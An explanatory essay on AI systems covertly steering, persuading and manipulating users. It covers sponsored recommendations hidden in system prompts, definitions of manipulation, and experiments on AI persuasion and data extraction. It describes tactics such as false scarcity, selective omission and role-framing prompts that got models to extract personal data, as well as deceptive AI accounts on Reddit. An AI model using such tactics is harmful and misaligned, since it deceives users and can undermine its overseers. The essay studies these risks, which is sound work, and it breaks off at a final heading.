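# Social engineering of users by AI systems: how covert persuasion and steering create risks of misalignment and abuse

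## What does it mean for an AI system to socially engineer its users?

An AI system socially engineers its users when it shapes what they believe or choose without telling them, whether they want a product, a diagnosis or a view on an election. The steering sometimes comes from a business's instructions and sometimes from how a company trained the system, in which case it may be unplanned. People who work on AI safety worry about both because covert steering gives power to whoever controls the system and may accompany other bad behaviour that is harder to see.

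Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant which dishwasher would suit a small kitchen. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. One company, the developer, trained the model. Another, the operator, built the shopping service on it and wrote the system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and that the user usually never sees. In that prompt, the operator tells the assistant to favour Brand A, which pays for this treatment, and to keep quiet about the arrangement. The assistant recommends Brand A in the same helpful tone it would use for anything else.

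The companies that make the big chatbots say their products do not work this way. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the companies' public documentation as of May 2026. Ads in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot appear below the answer. Google can place ads below, above or, in some markets, inside its AI-written search summaries. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant Claude free of ads. Qiu and Mei found no public system that auctions off space in the text of the answer, though academics have designed several such auctions. In experiments that Qiu and Mei cite, users often failed to notice ads woven into a chatbot's reply.

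Users can counter a sponsor's influence with a short request, if they think to make one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a rerun of four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, this time with twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens (a sentence or two) removed the sponsor's advantage in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful.

An assistant can also end up steering users without any such line in its prompt. Developers commonly train models on user feedback, adjusting them to produce more of what users rate highly or keep using. If people reward answers that flatter or hurry them, the model can pick up a hidden objective, an aim not disclosed to the user, without anyone having written it down. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes both routes, through training and through prompts, and notes that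 in either case the user may experience the result as ordinary helpful advice. Researchers use the term misalignment when a system pursues aims or shows behaviour that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. The sponsored dishwasher is an odd case because the assistant did exactly what the operator instructed but not what the user asked.

How would anyone know that the steering worked, when the user might have bought Brand A anyway? The standard tool is a randomized experiment. Researchers assign people by chance either to the steered assistant or to a control group without the steering, and compare what the two groups do. Qiu and Mei write the quantity of interest as

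P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where x is the sponsor's product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation or situation, and π the intervention. The "do" marks something that somebody set on purpose, as opposed to something that merely happened, and ∅ stands for no intervention. So the formula is the chance that the product comes out on top with the steering, minus the chance without it. If 45 of every 100 people in the steered group bought Brand A and 30 of every 100 in the control group did, the effect would be 15 percentage points.

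Measuring an AI system's influence means comparing what users do with it and without it, so the result depends on what "without it" means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google DeepMind model against a control group that read information cards, but the cards were themselves one-sided. The comparison therefore shows what a steering chatbot adds to slanted reading material, not how a steering chatbot differs from a neutral one. Influence is also harder to measure the deeper it goes. Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers: naming a product, framing a whole category, redirecting what the user does next, and reshaping preferences over time. Recommending a particular dishwasher belongs to the first tier, which is the easiest to measure. If a user slowly comes to care about appliance brands over a year of chats,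 we can't observe what the same user would have cared about after a year with a neutral chatbot.

### Where the term comes from

In computer security, social engineering means getting past a defence by manipulating the people behind it. For example, a caller might pose as the IT desk and persuade an employee to reveal a password, without touching the software. The attacker here is an outsider, and a chatbot's first role in such attacks is as the outsider's tool, for instance to write better scam emails.

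An attacker can also manipulate a user through the user's own assistant. AI Engineering Explorer's *User Manipulation* describes this clearly, although it is an unsigned reference page and a weak source. The attacker gains influence over the assistant, for example through prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the assistant will read), and then uses the user's trust in it to obtain credentials or approval for a dangerous operation. The page also covers sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Sycophancy can have similar effects without an attacker.

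When applied to AI systems, "social engineering" still means exploiting trust, as it does in security, but the aim is to influence a purchase or an opinion rather than to obtain a password, and there need not be an attacker. This usage is loose, and researchers more often write about manipulation or influence. But the connection to security helps explain why security experts took an interest when advertising reached chatbots. Early in 2026, a security expert and a data scientist wrote about such advertising in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, recalling that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling".

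### The argument in steps

The case that covert steering is dangerous goes like this:

1. AI systems can shift what their users believe and choose. This is an empirical claim, and experiments with control groups can settle it. Akbulut and colleagues, for one, did find changes in both belief and behaviour.
2. Users often do not notice. This is empirical too, but awkward to test. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that merely asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can predispose them to answer yes.
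3. Attachment may deepen the effect. Some users form a parasocial attachment to a chatbot, a one-sided emotional bond with a figure that does not return it in the way a person would. Whether the bond makes them easier to steer is a further empirical question, and the "may" belongs in the claim until someone answers it.
4. Control of the steering is power. Operators already write prompts and developers already choose what to train for, so the means exist. That somebody will use them on a large scale, or build in a secret loyalty (a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group), is a prediction.
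5. A system that its makers train or allow to steer users is more likely to be misaligned in other ways, or harder to catch when it is. Researchers can test part of this today. They train a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and look for emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that nobody trained for. That the same will hold for much more capable systems is a prediction.

Only some of these steps depend on one another. The whole argument needs the first. The second distinguishes covert steering from open persuasion, such as a billboard, because people can discount an influence they notice. Attachment affects only the size of the problem. The last two steps are separate conclusions, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The more obedient a model is, the less reason there is to fear that it has aims of its own, but the more completely it serves whoever writes the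 prompt.

The "harder to catch" half of the fifth step doesn't depend on a theory of how bad behaviour spreads. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen describes influence over people as a weak link in many other AI risks, including loss of control and the unauthorised removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up). Human oversight is done by people, so a system that is good at influencing people can also influence its overseers.

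### Two early versions

AI safety researcher Beth Barnes set out much of this in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, in *Risks from AI persuasion*. The essay draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. Barnes treats the difference between training a system to persuade and training it to explain correctly as a special case of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. A developer who trains on customer feedback sees only how customers react, and a customer who hears a plausible error can react much as if it were true. The feedback will therefore tend to produce a system that tells people what they want to hear, even if no one intends to build a persuader. On contentious topics, Barnes expected assistants to get their best ratings by giving compelling arguments for the user's existing position and straw-man versions of the other side.

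This kind of feedback is also cheap. Barnes estimates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute chats and report their opinions afterward.

The essay describes two products that might come of this. A companion bot forms an emotional bond with its user over some months and affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would, but somebody else controls the opinions the bot expresses. An assistant bot is reliable on everyday matters where the user knows the right answer, so the user comes to trust it on matters where they don't, and lets it filter their news. The assistant seems more troubling because it doesn't depend on the user being lonely or gullible, since sensible people also rely on sources that have been right so far.

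Barnes was far from certain. The essay gives each bot a 30% chance of becoming feasible at least a year before AI could do long-horizon strategic planning, and a more extreme persuader a 15% chance, but calls these numbers "very made-up". It also gives good reasons for doubt: humans evolved among other humans who were trying to manipulate them, so easy ways to do it should be rare; political canvassing has small effects, if any; and past alarms about social media look overblown. Barnes thought the persuasion problem, taken separately from alignment, was perhaps ten times smaller than the standard scenarios of alignment failure, though a quarter of those scenarios might include society-wide persuasion. The essay also forecasts a free companion whose provider earns money from marketers by promoting their brands, which is similar to the dishwasher case except that it also involves affection.

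In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, a definition that deliberately leaves out intent. Their example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, though Google did not intend to convince him. They also imagine a user who asks a virtual romantic partner what to get for dinner, and the partner names a restaurant that pays for "airtime". The same partner could ask what the user thought of last night's political debate, then cast doubt on one of the candidates in terms tailored to that user.

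They then link persuasion to power. If persuasion can be bought, persuasive power shifts toward people with money, data, AI expertise and few legal restrictions. If most of that power sits in machines, human beliefs might come to depend on the small group that runs them, or on the machines' own incentives. Those two possibilities correspond to the fourth step of the argument and part of the fifth.

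None of this is strong evidence. Lemoine is a single case, and the restaurant example is hypothetical. Burtell and Woodside also list reasons why AI might be a weak persuader, including that it has no body, that it has no first-hand experience of the restaurant, and that people often distrust new technology. Neither text includes the stronger version of step five, in which training a model to steer users makes it worse in unrelated ways. But both show that the same mechanism could serve a company or a government, or could operate without serving anyone.

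### What makes influence manipulative

So far, "steering" has served as the definition, and it is deliberately broad. It covers both good arguments and cons, which most people would want to separate. Persuasion, in the narrow sense, changes someone's mind by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is supposed to differ from both, but philosophers disagree about how.

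In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most theories of manipulation into three families, according to whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion.

The best-known theory of technological manipulation, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that typically exploits some weakness in how people decide. The influence is hidden in that the target isn't conscious of how it works and couldn't easily become conscious of it. This view is attractive because it explains why manipulation feels like a violation. People can't weigh an influence along with everything else if they don't know about it.

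But plenty of manipulation happens in the open, including nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure. Barnes reported that Replika, a companion chatbot, had guilt-tripped its customers to keep them talking. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a phone does not hide what they want.

Noggle proposes the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention fixed on something of little relevance. When the manipulator uses pressure, the mistake is an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own better judgment. The account therefore covers both the con artist and the nag, though Noggle concedes that it remains to be seen whether the part about pressure will convince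 people. Theories that define manipulation by faulty mental states also differ on whether the standard for faultiness is the influencer's view or the facts. Only the second standard is easy to apply to AI, since the first requires knowing what a language model regards as faulty, or whether it has views at all.

Carroll and colleagues don't offer a single definition. They describe four axes along which definitions vary, and each comes with its own measurement problem.

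A system has an incentive to influence people, roughly, when doing so would raise its reward in training. One can look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world, and the reward. The system has an incentive to control a fact if a path runs from its decisions through that fact to its reward. For a recommender trained on total clicks over many months, one such path runs from the posts it shows to users' later tastes, and from those tastes to their later clicks. Training it only on the next click removes that path from the diagram, though Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning for profit may bring back the pressure to influence users. Even when the incentive exists, a weak or badly trained system may never act on it.

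They use "intent" without claiming that the system is conscious. A system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One formal version, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, requires roughly that the system performed the action, had other options, and had none that scored better by its own model of the world and its own utility function. This works for a chess program but is harder to apply to a language model, which has no utility function that anyone can simply look up.

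Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent and coerced if they don't. This definition leaves open what people are unaware of, which could be the system's decision procedure, its training, or the fact that a system is operating at all. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies incentive, intent and covertness to European law, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can backfire if regulators rely on it alone.

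Assessing harm, the last axis, requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, because people's views change all the time without any AI. It also requires judging which changes are bad. If someone's politics would have drifted left without a recommender but drift right with one, a diagram can't show whether that person was harmed.

Akbulut and colleagues draw the simplest distinction, between rational persuasion and harmful manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on transparent goals and on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which succeed only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Harmful manipulation deliberately gets around the listener's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They use "persuasion" for all influence on beliefs or behaviour, so they count manipulation as a kind of persuasion, but this differs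 from the narrow sense only in wording. They also separate process harm, which occurs in any attempt to get around someone's judgment, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

### Three dishwashers

Go back to the kitchen, with the same sponsor and the same hidden instruction, and let the assistant follow it in three different ways.

In the first version, the assistant says that only two machines remain at this price, when the warehouse is full of them. In the second, it lists five true advantages of Brand A but leaves out that the machine is the loudest on the market. In the third, it compares the brands fairly, mentions the noise, and argues that Brand A is still the best fit because it is the narrowest. That argument is sound, but the assistant never mentions that it has an instruction to prefer Brand A.

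None of these writers discusses dishwashers, so the verdicts below are applications of their definitions and open to dispute.

| Account | False scarcity | True but selective list | Honest argument, undisclosed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: hidden influence | Manipulation: the lie works on the fear of missing out | Manipulation: the user cannot easily see what is missing | Unclear: the motive is hidden, but the argument exploits no obvious weakness |
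| Noggle: induced mistake | Manipulation: a false belief | Manipulation, if the list leaves a distorted picture | Not manipulation, unless the choice depends on believing the adviser neutral |
| Carroll and colleagues: four axes | Covert, with likely harm | Covert; harm depends on how much the noise matters | Partly covert, with little or no harm |
| Akbulut and colleagues: rational persuasion or manipulation | Manipulation: misrepresentation | Manipulation, if the omission is there to get around the user's reasoning | Fits neither: sound reasons, but no transparent goal |

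False claims of scarcity are a clear case of social engineering, and any good definition should include them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) lists scarcity among the 17 tactics in its taxonomy, along with flattery and appeals to authority.

The selective list is the one that truthfulness rules would miss. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent plane crashes, all of them real. Every answer leaves something out, so every answer steers, but that is a weak defence of the operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a good reply to the same defence of nudges (small changes in how someone presents a choice). Passengers on a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that doesn't mean one of them may shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

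The definitions differ on the third dishwasher example. The user got good reasons and probably a good machine, but lost a reason to check harder, since most people scrutinise a recommendation more closely when they know the adviser is paid for it. That loss may be trivial for a single purchase, but across a million conversations the operator is choosing which honest arguments people hear. Buyers whom Brand B would have served just as well never hear the honest case for it. Sponsoring sincere arguments therefore has the same overall effect as giving buyers a selective list, even if no single conversation contains such a list.

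Covert steering is therefore a useful separate category. It means moving a user toward a belief or choice without disclosing that the system favours it, and it covers all three versions. The term describes only what the user didn't know, so covert steering isn't necessarily manipulative or wrong. Qiu and Mei are right that some commercial influence helps people who are short of time find what they want.

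### Manipulation without intent

In all three versions the operator had a purpose. Noggle considers a case with much less of one, in which an algorithm tries out different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever raises some target behaviour, such as purchases. The algorithm could easily settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, and its designers may never find out what those tricks are.

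Susser and his co-authors require intent, so on their theory unintended behaviour cannot be manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues' definition raises the same difficulty because it includes the word "deliberately". On the Mistake Account, if mistakes are judged by the facts, unintended behaviour can be manipulation, because a user who hurries to buy because of a false deadline makes the same mistake whoever or whatever invented it. For Carroll and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the behaviour is systematic. A system that keeps returning to a trick, and adapts it when users notice, behaves as if it were planning, whereas one that finds the trick once while exploring has hardly manipulated anyone.

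Some accounts of manipulation by humans also do not require conscious intent. In an example from Kate Manne that Noggle discusses, a woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, which is plausibly their purpose, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Michael Klenk goes further and treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer does not care whether the method reveals any real reasons to the target. This describes training on user feedback rather well, since the process reinforces whatever gets a good reaction, whether or not the reaction came from a good reason.

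Without a requirement of intent, the definition risks covering ordinary influence, since nearly every AI system influences the people who use it. As Carroll and colleagues say, a maths tutor that didn't change its students' beliefs would be useless. Harm or consent could distinguish the tutor from a con artist instead, though harm is hard to measure. Consent would work in this case, because the student gives it and the dishwasher buyer doesn't. The looser definition still seems better for judging risk, because requiring intent would exclude the systems whose makers understand them least. It also leaves designers responsible. One of the options Noggle lists is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designers failed to take enough care to prevent manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers stay responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable the systems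 become.

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty of establishing a model's intent by giving it a hidden aim themselves. Smith and colleagues, who define AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, did this in an experiment where 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some participants used an interface that exposed what the model was doing, and they moved 78% less toward its aim than the others. The interface also named the tactics and explained how they work, so some of the drop may come from the warning, and the result doesn't prove that manipulation works because it is hidden.

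## How far can an AI system change what people believe, do and reveal?

Experiments with tens of thousands of people now support the claim that AI systems can shift what their users believe and choose. In most of them, researchers paid people to discuss an issue with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. The chatbots changed people's minds, and in the hardest test so far they did so better than champion debaters. People still disagree about how well these results apply outside experiments.

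### AI against expert persuaders

That test comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and preregistered each one, filing its plans before collecting data. In total, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations.

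In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. Software then paired them with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. The six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade by giving information. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

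The researchers made a serious effort to find strong human competitors. They began with 132 ordinary online workers. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament for 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. The debaters had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and the best persuader in the group won £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. Finally, the researchers hired canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

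| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted people's views by 13 or 14 points, depending on the experiments included. They also won over more of the people who initially opposed the stance. Of these people, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

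The researchers estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, because averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive individuals. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average, and the highest, from a coached debater, was 9.9 points. The method pulls noisy individual results toward the group average, but the conclusion held without that adjustment.

The coached debaters in the table were having a rematch. In two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI systems in the same experiment, they went from 6.0 points behind to 4.1.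 (The 4.6 in the table uses an AI average from all three experiments.)

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world, fell from 4.1 points to zero. The rules of the experiment may have widened the original gap a little, since the debaters couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply.

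The fourth experiment measured real donations, because participants give up nothing by moving a slider. After the conversation, they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of their bonus, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 points more. The difference was 14.7 points, or about 15 pence a person. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

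### Why more facts persuade more

An earlier and larger study helps explain why volume matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant.

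The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, including moral reframing (arguing from values the listener already holds), did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effect across all conditions.

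Training for persuasion also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor picked one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, whose weights anyone can download. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models the same method added only about 0.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundred times as much computing power in the initial training.

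Personalization had surprisingly little effect. Giving the model a participant's opinion, the reasons behind it and, in some versions, details such as age and party added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. Akbulut and colleagues cite a conflicting 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

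The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Another AI model, whose judgments agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims in the 2025 study as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, with nearly 30% of the claims inaccurate. One possible explanation, from AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* (2025), is that a model that must keep producing claims runs out of accurate ones.

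False claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. Unfortunately, false claims don't seem to be less persuasive either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt the persuader had lied.

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the advantage of the information prompt is causal, but they didn't assign the number of claims, so this result doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion. Across the eight prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with so few prompts the uncertainty range ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The experiment that slowed the AI down is better evidence. It cut both the average number of claims per conversation, from about 37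 to 12, and the AI's advantage, though it also changed length and speed. Participants' ratings are also consistent with claims causing the persuasion. After talking to the slowed AI, they gave much lower marks for strength of argument and for how much they had learned, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

This makes it hard to say whether the chatbots were persuading in the narrow sense or manipulating. They gave reasons, which people can in principle inspect and reject. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is roughly one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. The chatbots also argued for only one side, so even an accurate one resembles the assistant that lists five true advantages of Brand A and leaves out the noise. These conversations seem to have the form of rational persuasion but give the listener little chance to exercise judgment.

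Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among voters in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*). They randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates during an election campaign. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video ads did, and that people were again persuaded by relevant facts and evidence.

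### Manipulative tactics and success

If people are persuaded by large numbers of facts, a model that uses guilt or fear more often won't necessarily be more effective. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was instructed to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. The control group read information cards.

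For the policy experiments, the researchers used another AI model to check each reply for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Despite this gap, the two versions did not differ significantly in these experiments in how far people changed their beliefs or whether they would sign a petition or donate. Both versions had larger effects than the cards on most of these measures.

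Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other people or raised doubts about the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model might appeal to guilt because the user is already resisting.

The instruction to manipulate did make a difference in some other cases. In finance it made people more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned toward, and in health it made them more likely to switch sides. Overall, the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without the instruction did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. That may be because the health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing. Results in India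 also differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on one subject in one country is a poor guide to how the same model would affect people on another subject elsewhere.

Covert steering is harder to catch because a model's use of manipulative tactics is only weakly linked to how much it influences people. Counting manipulative phrases in transcripts shows how a model treats people, which matters in its own right. But a model that uses few such phrases could still be very good at getting users to do what its operator wants.

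### How long the changes last

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Much less remains after longer gaps. In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the expert comparison answered a follow-up survey, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

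The effect decayed heavily, but it is a little surprising that a 14-minute chat with a machine still had any effect ten months later. That persistence makes it less likely that participants were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, found no fading in changes to moral judgments, which people supposedly hold more firmly than views on policy. The researchers recruited 53 people, mostly of student age, at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral subjects.

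The first chatbot argued for strictness when people had started lenient, and their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. It argued for leniency when they had started strict, and the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders was weak and inconsistent.

The ratings might have changed without the chatbot, though. It always pushed them toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people give them a second time. The control condition would mostly hide any such drift, because it included both high and low ratings, whose changes would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between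 the immediate and later ratings wasn't statistically significant. The study had few participants, and only 26 of them had any lenient ratings for the chatbot to raise. It is a good reason to run a larger study, but weak evidence that moral views are easier to change permanently than political ones.

### What people can be led to reveal

A system can also get its users to reveal personal information, which puts their privacy at risk and may give whoever runs the system information for steering them later. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built chatbots to do this by changing only the system prompt of freely available models. The models refused when the researchers simply told them to ask users for personal data, but complied when the prompt gave them a role such as investigator or detective and presented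 the task as building a profile.

The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to these chatbots or to an ordinary one. One malicious version bluntly asked for personal information at every turn. Another answered the user's question before asking for any. A third, which the researchers call reciprocal, also answered first, but it offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality.

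All three chatbots collected far more personal information than the ordinary chatbot. More than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed something personal, compared with 24% on a web form that offered a more personalised chat in return. Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and some revealed their income or health conditions.

The two cruder chatbots collected the most information, but people found them intrusive and often lied to them. The researchers could confirm that 40 participants had given false details, and 33 of these had talked to one of the cruder versions. The reciprocal chatbot collected less, but participants trusted it as much as the ordinary one and seldom gave it false answers. Zhan and colleagues call this approach the most effective, which is true if the goal is to get true answers without arousing suspicion rather than to collect the most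 information.

In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen describes AISI experiments in which 16,000 people played games of deception. Players had an incentive to keep information from their partner if the partner was an AI. Gausen calls the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting the secrets, but gives no scores. If players also had to work out whether their partner was an AI, some may have lost because they mistook it for a person. AISI warns that people who don't know whether they are talking to a person or an AI may share sensitive information more freely.

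### The case for doubt

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but doubts that they will matter as much as people fear. He thinks it is easier to persuade someone who is already listening than to get their attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. The shifts are also modest. A ten-point change might turn mild opposition into indifference, but it doesn't mean that ten people in a hundred will vote differently.

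Participants in the experiments were paid for their attention. In the 2025 study, they could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so they probably didn't find the conversations very tedious. However, they had signed up for online surveys, and most voters have never volunteered to debate an issue like public-sector pay with a chatbot.

Getting people's attention is also expensive. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating a chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, so most of that $48 to $75 must go toward getting people into the conversation.

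Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of this. They note that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is to each of them, so a mediocre message with a large audience can easily persuade more people than a brilliant one that few people read. The human persuaders in their experiments were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the AI's advantage may not hold against a friend or a family doctor.

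In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a post for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) is more sceptical about how persuasive AI systems are. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and spreading ideologies, and guesses that current systems rank somewhere between the median person and the median professional. The experiments suggest they rank higher, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world, because one would expect systems as good as professionals to have had more visible effects.

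Linch also thinks the donation result is overstated, because giving away part of a £1 windfall may reveal little about real donations. This seems right, since giving an extra 15 pence of money one has just received is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly direct debit.

In one field test, however, researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of real users for persuasiveness. The same model had ranked only around the 78th in a comparable test inside OpenAI, where contractors rated written arguments. The Reddit accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Ethics boards don't normally let researchers test such deception, so laboratory results may understate what an unscrupulous persuader could achieve. But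 people who post on that forum are already asking for counterarguments, which may make them easier to persuade.

The lack of visible effects is also weaker evidence against some kinds of influence than others. A mass campaign of persuasive chatbots would be hard to miss. In December 2025 AISI saw little evidence of malicious use at scale, though the 2026 paper cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now hold two-way text conversations with the public. An assistant that quietly favours certain products or opinions would leave fewer signs.

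### When the persuader is an assistant people already use

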